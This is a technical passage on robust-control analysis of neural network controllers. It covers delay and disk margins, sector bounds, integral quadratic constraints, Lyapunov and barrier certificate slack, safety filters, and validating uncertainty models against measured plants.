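The loop diverges from starting values above 2.98 even if the model is exact, so a gain margin for this loop means little without a stated range of motion. Engineers can compute the margin for very small motions, prove a margin for a chosen range, or introduce errors until the loop fails.

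### Linearising at the operating point

Near the target, a smooth network behaves like a linear controller whose gains are the network's slopes at the target. The slope of 3 tanh x at zero is 3, so the formulas for u = −3x apply and give a lower gain limit of 0.33, a phase margin of 71 degrees and a delay margin of 0.44 seconds.

Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, made this calculation for networks that fly a simulated quadcopter in a vertical plane. They computed optimal flights to a hover from 200,000 starting states and trained networks to reproduce the optimal thrust and tilt rate. For a small deviation z from hover, the closed loop is approximately

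dz/dt = (A_s + A_N) z.

The matrix A_s describes the quadcopter with its commands held fixed, and A_N describes the effect of the network's reactions. Automatic differentiation, which training already uses to calculate gradients, supplies the network's slopes for A_N. If the network acts on a state that is τ seconds old, the eigenvalues λ solve

det(A_s + A_N e^(−λτ) − λI) = 0,

and the delay margin is the smallest τ that puts an eigenvalue on the imaginary axis.

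Izzo and colleagues analysed 27 networks, with one to nine hidden layers of 50, 100 or 200 neurons. All were stable at hover, but their delay margins ranged from 22 to 140 milliseconds. The three networks with a single hidden layer had the largest margins, 134 to 140 milliseconds, but their imitation error was about four times that of most deeper networks. Among the deeper networks, accuracy did not predict the margin. Two of them had almost equal mean errors, 0.0059 and 0.0060, but tolerated delays of 71 and 24 milliseconds respectively.

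This happens because training compares the network's commands with the optimal ones over the whole range of flight, while the margin depends on the slopes of the network's commands at the hover point. Two networks can give nearly the same commands and still have different slopes there. The optimal commands also have no slope at that point for the network to imitate, because they jump there.

The resulting margins can be misleading for larger motions. In *Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations*, Li, Öztürk and colleagues (2019) calculated a delay margin of 63.8 milliseconds at hover for a similar network. When they simulated a fast manoeuvre with a delay of 36 milliseconds, the drone neither followed the optimal path nor settled into a hover at the end. They point out that the calculated margin mostly describes hovering. For this manoeuvre, it overstates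 the tolerable delay by at least 77 per cent.

Some networks adjust a controller's gains during operation, so the linear approximation changes over time. *Data-Driven Adaptive PID Control Based on Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) recalculates the margin at every instant as if the gains were constant. In one simulation, the gains reached values that would make a fixed controller unstable, and the response diverged once the gains were frozen at 25 seconds. According to the paper, these instantaneous margins do not guarantee global stability.

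### Sector bounds and integral quadratic constraints

To cover a range of motion, one can replace each neuron with a bound on its behaviour. The graph of w = tanh v lies between the horizontal axis and the line w = v. More generally, if a graph lies between lines of slope m₁ and m₂, then

(w − m₁v)(m₂v − w) ≥ 0

for every input v. This is a sector bound. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, use it with slopes 0 and 1 for saturation and for neurons that output zero when their input is negative. If the input to tanh stays between −2 and 2, the lower slope can be raised to 0.48, because tanh 2 is 0.96.

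A sector bound works for a neuron because the output depends only on the present input. A motor with a lag can keep pushing after its command has returned to zero, so no inequality between present input and present output can describe it. One can still limit the total. Suppose an uncertain block has input q and output p, and the energy of p is never more than α² times the energy of q. Then

∫(α²q² − p²) dt ≥ 0,

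with the integral running from the start to any later time. This is an integral quadratic constraint.

The method removes the uncertain block from the equations and keeps only the constraint on p and q (Zenati and Aouf, 2026, *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*). Anything proved for all signals that satisfy the constraint also holds for the real block. Other constraints apply to filtered versions of p and q, which lets them describe a delay or an error that grows with frequency.

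*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) combines sector bounds for the neurons with integral constraints for the plant's uncertainty. The analyst first chooses a range for the inputs to the first layer of neurons and uses it to compute a sector for every neuron. The proof then covers a set of states V(x) ≤ c for which those inputs stay within the range.

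For the single neuron, the whole proof fits in a few lines. Let w = tanh x, so the policy commands −3w. The disk of gain and phase errors with zero skew, f = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), can be written as a block that adds an extra input p to the command:

u = −3w + p, where p = δq and q = −3w + p/2.

Solving these equations for u gives f times the command, as required. Now take V = x² and look for positive numbers λ₁ and λ₂ such that

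2x(x − 3w + p) + λ₁(w − 0.48x)(x − w) + λ₂(α²q² − p²) < 0

for all values of x, w and p except when all three are zero. The first term is dV/dt. The second is never negative for the real neuron while x is between −2 and 2, and the integral of the third is never negative for the real error. Integrating the inequality therefore shows that V is always below its starting value, so x never leaves the range in which the sector bound is valid. Because the inequality is strict, x also goes to zero.

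With λ₁ = 8 and λ₂ = 1.8, the inequality holds for α = 0.35. The loop is therefore stable from any starting value between −2 and 2 for every error in the corresponding disk, including gain factors from 0.70 to 1.42. α cannot be much larger, because in the table of starting values the loop fails from x = 2 at a gain factor of 0.69, which corresponds to α = 0.365. The linearised loop has a disk margin of 1, nearly three times the 0.35 certified here.

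The wider sector with slopes 0 and 1 is valid for every x, but it cannot give a proof here because it allows w = 0, a neuron that never responds, and the plant is unstable without control. A range of 1 instead of 2 would allow α up to 0.78, so accepting a smaller region gives a larger margin.

### Training a network with a guaranteed disk margin

*Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) extends this calculation to a test for larger networks and then to a training method. It treats the network as a linear system connected to a list of activation functions. The function V is now zᵀXz, where z contains the states of both the plant and the controller and X is an unknown matrix. Each neuron adds a sector bound with its own multiplier, and each uncertain input adds an integral constraint.

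The condition is again that a quadratic expression is never positive, which is a matrix inequality. In the paper's example, the expression has 21 variables: four states, 16 neuron outputs and one error signal. The solver must find 27 numbers, ten in X and 17 multipliers. For a fixed controller and α, the inequality is linear in these unknowns, so the search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve. Repeating the test with larger or smaller α gives the largest disk that passes. This is a lower bound on the disk margin, because a failed test does not show that the loop is unstable.

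The proof uses the sector with slopes 0 and 1, so it holds for inputs of any size. As in the small example, this sector includes neurons whose output is always zero. The linear part of the controller must therefore achieve the required disk margin without the neurons, which can help only with performance.

Training alternates between improving the reward and restoring the margin:

1. A reinforcement learning step changes the controller's parameters to increase the reward.
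2. The solver tests whether the new controller has the required disk margin. If it does, training continues from there.
3. If not, the algorithm projects the controller, which means replacing it with a nearby one that passes.

A direct projection is intractable because the matrix inequality multiplies the controller's parameters by the unknown entries of X. Junnarkar and colleagues avoid most of these products by changing variables. They project in the new variables with the uncertainty multipliers held fixed, then return to the original parameters and find the closest controller that the resulting X certifies.

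They tested the method on a simulated cart carrying a flexible rod and required α = 0.353 with zero skew, which guarantees at least 3 decibels of gain margin and 20 degrees of phase margin. The reward favours small deviations and small forces, and its maximum is 4,000. They trained each type of controller three times:

| Controller | Certified disk margin | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two types of unconstrained network | none | about 3,000 |
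| Network with projection | 0.353 | about 2,250 |
| Linear controller with projection | 0.353 | about 1,500 |

The network achieved 50% more reward than a linear controller with the same guarantee, but about a quarter less than the unconstrained networks. The paper gives no margins for the unconstrained networks, so it is unclear how much robustness the network gained in exchange for the lower reward. The required margin is also small compared with the 45 degrees of phase margin that the military specification required for the X-29.

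Junnarkar and colleagues certified the margin on a rigid model that treats the cart and rod as a single 1.2-kilogram mass, but they trained the controllers and measured their rewards on the flexible model. They present this as a demonstration of designing with a simpler model, and do not report checking whether the flexible model lies in the certified set.

The certified disk does not cover the flexible model. With the masses given in the paper, the flexible model's response at the tip of the rod is about −0.13 times the rigid model's at high frequencies, because the tip initially moves against the push. The disk contains real factors only from 0.70 to 1.43. The loop may well be stable, since a controller with little gain at high frequencies would hardly excite the flexing, and the rewards suggest that the controller kept the rod under control for the two seconds of each run. Proving stability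 would require a different uncertainty set that allows large errors at high frequencies and smaller ones elsewhere.

The simulation also limits the force to 20 newtons, a limit the rigid model leaves out. This limit acts like a reduction in gain, and the certified set includes nonlinear errors of that kind. The certificate therefore still applies while the commanded force is below about 28 newtons, because the delivered force is then at least 0.70 of the command.

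### Other tests and other kinds of error

Sector bounds take little computation but discard most of what is known about a network, because they allow each neuron to follow any curve between two lines and even to switch between curves over time. The Berkeley thesis *Robustness of Neural Network Controllers* reduces this loss by using integral constraints only for the plant's uncertainty and checking the network by branch-and-bound. For a pendulum with an uncertain input, *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) certified a region 7.6 times as large as a matrix-inequality test did, before any further training.

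Projection can also be avoided. *React to Surprises* (2025) starts with an ordinary stabilising controller that predicts the next measurement, and gives the network only the difference between prediction and measurement. If the model is exact, the network's commands do not affect this difference, so the network creates no feedback loop that could become unstable. Model error creates such a loop, and the small-gain theorem then limits how strongly the network may react. The architecture enforces this limit, so stability doesn't depend on how training goes. In a cart-and-pole test with an uncertain pole mass, removing a filter that lets the limit vary with frequency worsened performance, because the same limit then had to apply at all frequencies.

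Uncertainty in physical quantities, such as a spring's stiffness, is awkward to describe as a disk of gain and phase errors. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, assume a discrete-time linear plant in which every matrix entry can vary within a known range. Testing the matrix inequality at every combination of extreme values proves stability for all values in between, but the number of combinations doubles with each uncertain entry, so they derive a single, slightly stricter inequality instead.

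For three carts connected by springs, with stiffness and damping each uncertain by 5 per cent, the full test took 673 seconds and the stricter one 0.17 seconds. The stricter test certified a region only 0.7 per cent smaller. With four carts, the full test did not finish in three hours, while the stricter one took 0.32 seconds.

The small loss is measured against the full test, which is already conservative because it relies on sector bounds. Treating matrix entries as independent can make the test more conservative. For example, a pendulum's length affects three entries, but the test also allows combinations of values that no single length could produce. The ranges also don't include hidden states, so the guarantee doesn't cover a motor lag.

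Zenati and Aouf use integral constraints to bound the difference between the outputs of the real loop and a trusted linear one, assuming that both start from the same known state. For a robot arm with one joint, they report that the accumulated error in angle is at most 4 per cent of the combined size of the command and the reference motion. The only plant uncertainty in this example is the difference between θ and sin θ, so the bound does not cover a wrong mass or a slow motor.

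The 4 per cent figure also conflicts with the derivatives listed in the paper. They imply that, near rest, the network's torque rises by 11.2 units per radian, while gravity's restoring torque rises by only 10. An arm with those values would move away from rest, so the bound and the derivatives cannot both apply to the same stable loop.

### Injecting errors until the loop fails

Formal methods do not yet cover most learned controllers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) finds that most methods designed for delays rely on empirical performance and offer no formal stability guarantee. For these controllers, engineers can insert an error between the controller and the plant and increase it until the loop fails.

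*Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes the procedure for finding the delay margin. One resets the system near its operating point, feeds the policy measurements that are d seconds old, and checks whether the motion settles. If it does, the delay margin appears to be larger than d; if not, it is smaller. Repeating the test with other delays narrows the range. Multiplying the signal by a factor instead of delaying it tests the gain margin in the same way. The method needs no equations for the plant or the network, so it also works on hardware, where it measures the tolerance that remains after the machine's own lags.

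A failed test proves that, for the conditions tested, the margin is no larger than the error that caused the failure, but a passed test is weaker evidence. For the single-neuron policy, tests that start at x = 0.5 would suggest that the gain can fall to 0.36 of its modeled value, but from x = 2 the loop already fails at 0.69. Short tests can also miss a failure. At a gain factor of 0.32, a deviation of 0.01 grows by only about half in ten seconds, and sensor noise could easily hide that growth.

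Proof therefore gives a lower bound on the margin, and injection gives an upper bound. For the single neuron with starting values between −2 and 2, the matrix inequality proves a disk margin of at least 0.35, and the failure at a gain factor of 0.69 shows that the margin is at most 0.365. The gap may be much wider for a large network, and only the lower bound can support a guarantee.

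## How much model error can a Lyapunov or barrier certificate absorb?

A certificate's inequality usually holds by more than the proof requires, and this excess is called certificate slack. If the Lyapunov function V falls faster on the nominal model than required, it will still fall on a plant that differs somewhat from the model. A short calculation converts the slack into a tolerated model error.

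### Slack in a Lyapunov function

Suppose a checker has proved that on the nominal model, dx/dt = f(x), the rate ∇V·f is at most −W(x), where W is positive everywhere except at the target. The plant obeys dx/dt = f(x) + e, where e is the model error. Then

dV/dt ≤ −W(x) + ∇V(x)·e,

so V falls wherever ∇V·e is smaller than W. An engineer who knows only the size of e has to assume the worst direction, which is along ∇V, and can then tolerate any error smaller than W/|∇V|.

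The scalar plant with b = 1 and u = −2x gives dx/dt = −x + e. For V = x², W is 2x² and ∇V is 2x, so the tolerated error is anything smaller than |x|. An error proportional to x does no harm below 100 per cent: if |e| is at most r|x| with r below 1, then dV/dt ≤ −2(1 − r)V. An error of constant size c is another matter, because the tolerance shrinks to zero at the target. V is sure to fall only while x is more than c away from zero, and the solution satisfies

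|x(t)| ≤ exp(−t)|x(0)| + (1 − exp(−t))c.

As with the earlier disturbance bound, the state ends up within c of the target. A loop with this kind of bound is input-to-state stable, meaning that its distance from the target is at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on the starting state and decays to zero over time. The second depends on the largest disturbance so far and is zero if there has been no disturbance.

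Bounding only the size of the error underestimates how much error the certificate can tolerate. If the motor's strength b differs from 1, the error is 2(1 − b)x, which is smaller in magnitude than |x| for b between 0.5 and 1.5. The lower limit is exact, but the upper one arises only because the bound ignores the error's direction. A stronger motor pushes x towards zero and makes V fall faster.

Slack also belongs to the function V and not to the loop, as the rod from the first section shows. Its policy cancels gravity for a weight of 0.15 kilograms and then acts like a spring, and the proof used

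V = 0.5 θ² + 0.0375 θω + 0.01875 ω².

A heavier weight adds gravity that the policy does not cancel and makes the rod slower to turn. With both effects included in dV/dt, this V still falls at every angle up to half a turn for weights up to about 0.193 kilograms. With 0.2 kilograms it rises at some states, for example at θ = 0.1 radians and ω = 0.5 radians per second. The proof then fails, but this is little evidence of instability, because the policy keeps the rod upright with any weight up to 0.354 kilograms, at which point the extra gravity overcomes the spring.

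### More slack can mean less tolerance of delay

More slack can make a controller more robust to disturbances but less tolerant of delay, so it is a mistake to treat slack as a general measure of robustness or to train for as much of it as possible. For the scalar plant with u = −kx, dV/dt is −2(k − 1)V, so raising k from 2 to 10 multiplies the slack by nine. A constant disturbance of size c then leaves x within c/9 of the target instead of within c, but the tolerated delay falls from 0.60 to 0.15 seconds.

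This is because, as in the obstacle example, the error caused by a delay depends on the policy. With a delay of τ, the delivered input differs from the commanded one by k times the change in x over the last τ seconds. Since x changes at a rate of at most about (1 + k) times its own size, this error can reach k(k + 1)τ|x|, while the slack covers only (k − 1)|x|. The error therefore grows roughly as the square of the gain, while the slack grows only linearly. Razumikhin's theorem, a standard result on equations with delay, makes this comparison rigorous and guarantees stability for delays up to 0.17 seconds with k = 2 and 0.08 seconds with k = 10. Both figures are well below the exact margins, but they correctly show that the policy with k = 2 tolerates more delay, whereas the slack alone would suggest the opposite.

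### One certificate for a whole set of plants

Measuring the slack after finding a certificate means accepting whatever model error the certificate happens to tolerate. A robust certificate instead starts from the uncertainty set, and the checker must confirm that the same V satisfies the inequality for every plant in that set.

For the rod, changing one coefficient is enough. Replacing 0.5 θ² with 0.375 θ² gives a function that decreases for every weight from 0.15 to 0.2 kilograms. On the original plant, however, the new function proves only that V shrinks at a rate of at least 1.1 per second, compared with 2.0 for the old one, even though the motion is the same.

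For a neural network the search for V is again a matter of training, and the error enters the inequality that the checker has to verify. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, suppose that someone supplies a bound ε(x) on the size of the error, which may vary with the state. In the simplest case they require

∇V·f + |∇V| ε(x) ≤ −W(x)

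outside a small ball around the target. This is the slack condition from above with the worst direction built in. Inside the ball nothing is proved, so the guarantee is that the state enters a somewhat larger set around the ball and stays there.

The pendulum weighs one kilogram and is one metre long. The model leaves out friction and an oscillating torque of up to 0.1 newton-metres, so ε(x) has to cover both. The largest set the checker certified covers between 72 and 75 per cent of the states with angles up to half a turn and speeds up to 3 radians per second. An earlier neural method reached 29 per cent and a linear quadratic regulator 23 per cent.

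Wei and colleagues write that their method does not certify stability for an unknown model, and that the guarantee is exactly as strong as the error bound ε(x), which must be obtained separately. They also show how such a bound depends on the policy. If the mismatch between plant and model is zero at the target and changes by at most K₁ per unit of state and K₂ per unit of input, a policy of steepness γ faces an error of up to (K₁ + K₂γ)|x|. A steep policy can therefore have plenty of slack and still need all of it to absorb the model error.

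### A pendulum with an uncertain motor

A gain margin describes error in the motor's strength. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, by Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, studies this error on a pendulum with the same mass, length and friction as the rod but a much weaker motor, limited to 0.75 newton-metres. The delivered torque may differ from the commanded torque by up to 25 per cent at any instant. This covers every constant gain from 0.75 to 1.25, and gains that vary within that range over time or with the size of the command.

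The controller is a small recurrent network with two internal states and eight neurons. Solving matrix inequalities gives the initial controller and the initial V. Training then searches for states and model errors that violate the certificate inequality, penalises those violations, and rewards a larger certified set. Branch-and-bound checks the result, treating the unknown model error as another variable whose range it can split.

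In a second test, the motor was exact but an outside torque of up to 0.075 newton-metres acted on the rod. The controller had to keep the state in the set and also keep its root-mean-square size within 100 times that of the disturbance, which is a loose limit. The areas below are in radians times radians per second, and the times cover training and checking on a desktop computer.

| Method | Uncertain motor: area | Time | Outside torque: area | Time |
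|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.80 | 2 s | 0.16 | 2 s |
| Branch-and-bound, same controller and V | 6.0 | 21 min | 8.2 | 9 min |
| V retrained | 7.1 | 106 min | 10.8 | 36 min |
| Controller and V retrained | 8.1 | 115 min | 12.5 | 32 min |

The paper's headline figure, a certified region up to 78 times as large, comes from the test with the outside torque. For the uncertain motor, the gain is tenfold. Most of the gain in both tests comes from changing the checker. With the same controller and the same V, the region already grows by a factor of 51 in the torque test and 7.6 in the motor test. The matrix inequalities replace the sine and the torque limit with sector bounds, which shrink the certified region far more than training later enlarges it. Retraining the controller as well as V adds another 14 to 16 per cent.

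Some of the difference between 12.5 and 8.1 comes from the motor's physical limits. The motor can only just match the pull of gravity on the rod. If it delivers a quarter less torque than commanded, it cannot hold the rod at rest beyond about 50 degrees from the vertical. If it faces the outside torque instead, the limit is about 67 degrees. No certificate could include resting states beyond these angles.

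The proof has limits that matter on real hardware. It covers a model that advances by Euler's method in steps of 0.01 seconds. The discretization error is probably small at that step size, but the proof doesn't bound it. Like most numerical checks, the proof also excludes a small neighbourhood of the target.

The third limit is that the bound compares the torque error with the command at the same instant, so, like the sector bounds for neurons, it cannot describe a lag or delay, however short. Integral quadratic constraints can describe errors that depend on past inputs, and Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak leave the extension to them for future work.

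### Barrier functions under a bounded error

For a barrier function the calculation is much the same, but the result is a larger set instead of a remaining distance from the target. Suppose dh/dt ≥ −a h on the model, and the model error changes dh/dt by at most c. On the plant,

dh/dt ≥ −a h − c.

If the plant starts in the safe set, where h is at least zero, it may leave that set, but it stays in the slightly larger set where h is at least −c/a. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the state stays in such a relaxed safe set despite disturbances. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (Lyu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) defines the general property, called input-to-state safety. A system has this property if the distance by which the state leaves the safe set is at most a function of the largest disturbance so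 far, and that function is zero when there is no disturbance.

Under this guarantee, the possible safety violation grows gradually with the disturbance. The guarantee needs no bound on the disturbance in advance, but it doesn't keep the machine inside the original safe set. An engineer who does have a bound can use h − c/a as the barrier function, so that the enlarged set is the original safe set. A larger a also reduces the violation, but it lets the machine approach the boundary faster and brake later, which makes delays more dangerous.

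The filter can also correct more strongly where disturbances have a larger effect. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (Krstic, 2021) gives the example dx/dt = u + (1 + x²)d, where x should stay at or below zero and the disturbance d has a larger effect the farther x is from zero. Besides the usual correction, the filter subtracts (1 + x²)² from the command. Since −(1 + x²)² + (1 + x²)d is never more than d²/4, a disturbance of size D can push x at most D²/4 past the boundary, which is 0.25 for D = 1. However, the filter subtracts the extra term everywhere, even when there is no disturbance. At x = −2, well inside the safe set, the term is already 25.

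### Filters and a slow actuator

Delay and lag need a bound with memory here as well. For the point mass that clipped an obstacle because of a delay of 0.13 seconds, Seiler and colleagues built a filter that allows for the delay. Let u be the command and u + w the force that reaches the mass. At each frequency the error w can be only so large compared with u, so they design a linear filter whose output z, driven by u, is at least that large. This gives the integral constraint

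∫ e^(at)(z² − w²) dt ≥ 0,

from the start to any later time. The factor e^(at) matches the rate a in the barrier condition. The safety filter then has to choose a command for which

dh/dt − λ(z² − w²) ≥ −a h

whatever the value of w, where λ is a positive number that the designer picks. Multiplying by e^(at) and integrating up to time T gives

e^(aT) h(T) − h(0) ≥ λ ∫ e^(at)(z² − w²) dt ≥ 0,

so h never becomes negative. The proof needs no limit on w at any single instant.

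For the worst-case w, the model's dh/dt has to exceed −a h by g²/(4λ) + λz², where g is the rate at which the input changes h. A small λ makes the first term large, and the mass takes a wide detour. A large λ increases the second term, which grows with the square of the command. At some states a stronger command may then raise the required rate faster than it raises dh/dt, leaving no command that satisfies the condition. Seiler and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the filter finds a solution at every instant, and they do not prove that it always will. In their simulation, with λ = 0.1, the filter always found one, the mass kept clear of the obstacle, and the commands oscillated less than before.

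### Gain margins of safety filters

The standard safety filter makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies the barrier condition, so while it is active it leaves no slack in that condition. For example, the plant dx/dt = 1 + u drifts towards the boundary x = 0, and an ordinary controller that commands u = 1 pushes it there faster. With a = 1, the filter changes the command to −1 − x, which exactly cancels the drift at the boundary. If the motor delivers only 90 per cent of that command, x crosses the boundary and settles at 0.11.

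Krstic found that such filters are not optimal over all future time. Doubling the filter's correction makes them optimal for a cost that rewards safety and penalises departures from the ordinary controller's command. In the example, the command becomes −3 − 2x, and the plant stays safe as long as the motor delivers at least a third of that command. The doubled filter also holds x at −1, where the standard one would let it come up to the boundary. Krstic describes such filters as conservative, favouring safety over "alertness".

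Lyu and colleagues asked whether filters that are optimal in this sense have the same gain margin as optimal regulators, which tolerate any gain above half the modelled value. The answer depends on whether the plant's own drift and the ordinary controller each push outwards or inwards at the boundary of the safe set.

| Plant's drift | Ordinary controller | Gain range with a safety guarantee |
|---|---|---|
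| Outwards | Outwards | 0.5 upwards, no limit |
| Outwards | Inwards | 1 upwards, no limit |
| Inwards | Outwards | 0.5 to 1 |

The last row shows that a motor stronger than the model assumes can be unsafe. Suppose the drift is −1 and the ordinary controller commands 0.9. Their sum at the boundary points inward, so the filter does not intervene. But a motor that is 20 per cent too strong turns 0.9 into 1.08, which overcomes the drift. The filter intervenes only after the state has crossed the boundary, and x settles at 0.13.

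With an altered gain, the proof guarantees a return to the safe set only from nearby states, so a large disturbance could push the plant too far away for that guarantee to hold. Lyu and colleagues propose a redesign that restores the range from 0.5 upwards in all cases and guarantees a return from any state, but it requires more control effort.

These margins apply only to safety. Mousavi and colleagues showed with an aircraft example that a loop can lose stability at a gain the safety proof still covers. An engineer therefore needs both safety and stability margins, and neither accounts for lag.

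### Networks that imitate a robust predictive controller

Another approach is to train a network to copy a controller that already tolerates errors. At every time step, a predictive controller finds the sequence of commands that minimises an objective while keeping the model within its limits. It applies the first command, then repeats the optimisation from the new state. A robust version uses tighter limits in the optimisation so that the real state stays within the true limits despite errors. The optimisation may take too long on small processors.

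*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) treats the network's error in approximating the original controller as another disturbance. If the original controller is designed to tolerate input errors of size ε, its guarantees still hold when the network replaces it, provided the network's command never differs from the original's by more than ε. This bound must be shown to hold at every state, not only those used in training.

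The argument rests on steepness. Suppose the network is within ε₀ of the original controller at every training state, and every other state lies within δ of a training state. If the two controllers have steepness L₁ and L₂, the difference anywhere is at most

ε₀ + (L₁ + L₂)δ.

For a chemical reactor with four state variables, the design allowed ε = 0.05, a tenth of the input range, and ε₀ = 0.01. With steepness values of 3.15 for the original controller and 3.5 for the network, δ must be 0.006. Covering the permitted states that densely took 6.4 million training points. At 21 milliseconds per optimisation, computing them one after another would take about 37 hours. The network needs 0.6 milliseconds per command, about 35 times less than the original controller. Its largest error in 100 test runs was 0.0009, far below the allowed 0.05.

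Training enforces the network's steepness limit, but the certificate relies on an estimate of the original controller's steepness from 10,000 sampled states. As with the Lipschitz constants discussed earlier, this estimate can be too low because the sample can miss the steepest point. The theorem also requires each state to have a nearby training state in the same smooth region of the original controller's law, and Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense coverage alone does not ensure this.

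Part of the disturbance these designs tolerate is reserved for the network's error in imitating the original controller, which leaves less for errors in the model. In the reactor example, the design allows for a disturbance of 0.0035 per step, and the network's imitation error may use up 0.0025 of it. In a second example, a drone moving vertically, the design reserves 0.15 per step for the network and 0.001 for everything else. At hover, a drone only 0.2 per cent heavier than modelled would exceed that 0.001. The drone's guarantee therefore covers the error from replacing the original controller with a network, but almost no error in the model of the drone.

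In robust Lyapunov learning, the checker examines the network itself, so there is no imitation error to allow for and all of the tolerance ε(x) can cover error in the plant model. However, the imitated controller comes with limits on every state variable and near-optimal performance, neither of which a Lyapunov function provides.

### What a larger set costs

In predictive control, a larger set reduces the operating range. The drone's planner looks 30 steps ahead, and its model lets an error grow by up to 5 per cent per step. An allowance of 0.151 per step therefore accumulates to 9.4 by the end of the horizon. The planner has to stay that far from every limit, which removes 31 per cent of the permitted altitude range and 37 per cent of the speed range. Doubling the allowance would double these losses. Most of the loss arises because the planner assumes that nothing will correct the errors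 along the way. Alsmeier and colleagues note that a second feedback controller could slow the growth, but only under further assumptions that they do not analyse.

For Lyapunov certificates the larger bill is computing time, and it rises steeply with the number of state variables. Wei and colleagues report how long their checker took to verify that V falls under the worst permitted disturbance:

| System | State variables | Time |
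|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 h |

These times are for the smallest networks tested, running on a graphics processor. Adding two layers to V raised the time for the cart and pole from 13 to 78 seconds. The solver *dReal* took about 15 minutes on the pendulum in the runs that finished, and it had not finished the robot arm after 12 hours. Limiting V to half its steepness cut the arm's time to 5.1 hours, because the checker can then draw conclusions about larger boxes.

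An uncertain parameter can add as much to the checker's work as another state variable would. If the plant's equations are linear in the parameter, as they are in a motor's strength, the checker only has to test the parameter's extreme values. Otherwise it has to split the parameter's range along with the state. A pendulum with five uncertain parameters could become a seven-dimensional problem, which, judging by the table, would be much harder to check.

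## How can anyone know that the real plant lies within the tolerated errors?

A certificate may tolerate an error of up to 25 per cent in a motor's torque, but no calculation on the model shows whether the real motor is within that limit. Someone has to measure the motor and turn the measurements into a bound on the model error, and every method for doing this adds its own assumption.

### Data can refute an uncertainty set but not confirm it

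Suppose an engineer assumes that a motor's relative error δ is at most 0.2 and that the torque sensor's error n is at most 0.1. The reading y for a command u is then

y = (1 + δ)u + n.

The real motor is 25 per cent too strong, which puts it outside this set, and the sensor is exact. For u = 1 the reading is 1.25, which the model can reproduce with δ = 0.2 and n = 0.05. For u = 4 the reading is 5.0, but the model allows at most 4.9, so this test rules out the set. Tests that used only small commands would not have revealed the mismatch.

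Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, turned this comparison into a general test for the uncertainty sets of robust control. Their model combines a known linear part with perturbations of bounded size and noise of bounded energy. The set is wrong if no permitted combination of perturbation and noise reproduces a recording exactly. For a large class of models, quadratic optimisation gives a computable necessary condition for such a combination to exist. Finding a combination shows only that this recording doesn't contradict the set, and a future experiment still might. Smith and Doyle therefore call "model validation" a misleading term, because experiments can only invalidate a model.

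How much of a discrepancy is noise and how much is model error also cannot be determined from a recording alone. If the sensor error is at most 0.1, the reading of 1.25 fits any δ from 0.15 to 0.35. The split matters because a gain error can destabilise a linear loop, while additive noise cannot. Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan (2025) compute both ends of such a range in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification*. The optimistic figure is the smallest uncertainty that explains the data, here 0.15, and the pessimistic figure is the largest that the data allow, here 0.35. They prove that the optimistic figure never falls as data accumulate, so an engineer who stops testing early tends to get a figure that is too small. The pessimistic figure exists only if the data limit the uncertainty, and here it is reliable only if the assumed limit on sensor error is correct.

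A certificate can therefore state that the controller stabilises every plant in the set and that the set is consistent with certain recordings, but it should not state that the real plant has been shown to lie in the set. The template given earlier could have a seventh entry that records how many machines the engineers tested, with which commands and under what conditions, and what they assume about everything else.

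### Which differences matter under feedback

The simplest comparison between a model and a machine sends the same command to both and compares the responses. It can mislead in either direction. Consider three plants:

- Plant A: dx/dt = −x + 100u
- Plant B: dx/dt = x + 100u
- Plant C: plant A with two motor lags of 0.025 seconds each

Under the constant command u = 1, A's output settles at 100 and C's stays within 4.5 of A's throughout, while B's grows without limit. From this test, C appears to be a good match for A and B a very poor one.

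With the feedback law u = r − x, where r is the desired value, Plant A becomes dx/dt = −101x + 100r and settles at 0.99r. Plant B becomes dx/dt = −99x + 100r and settles at 1.01r, almost as quickly. Plant C becomes unstable, because two of the three solutions of (s + 1)(0.025s + 1)² + 100 = 0 have positive real parts.

The gap metric measures the distance between plants in a way that reflects this. In the version called the ν-gap, which appeared earlier in connection with delays, one compares the frequency responses P₁ and P₂ through

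|P₁ − P₂| / (√(1 + |P₁|²) √(1 + |P₂|²))

and takes the largest value over all frequencies. (The plants must also pass a test that counts how often a related curve circles the origin. If they fail it, the distance is 1.) Where both responses are much larger than 1, the denominator is huge and even a large difference counts for little, since strong feedback suppresses it. Where both are much smaller than 1, the difference is itself small. The distance therefore depends mostly on frequencies where the responses are near 1, which for u = r − x means near the gain crossover.

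The ν-gap between A and B is 0.02, and between A and C it is 0.89. The robustness figure of u = r − x on plant A is 0.71, which is larger than the first gap but smaller than the second, so the theorem guarantees that the controller stabilises B but does not guarantee that it stabilises C. These values depend on the units of x and u, so engineers have to scale the plant to suit the intended controller before computing them.

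Tests should therefore excite the machine hardest around the crossover frequency. An engineer can tolerate a poor match at low frequencies, where slow open-loop tests would show it most clearly. The ν-gap still has to be estimated from limited data, because nobody measures a response at every frequency or on every machine.

### Identifying a linear plant

If the plant is linear and its number of state variables is known, statistics can bound the error of a fitted model. Recht, in *Coarse-ID Control*, describes a method by Sarah Dean and colleagues, Recht among them, that has three steps:

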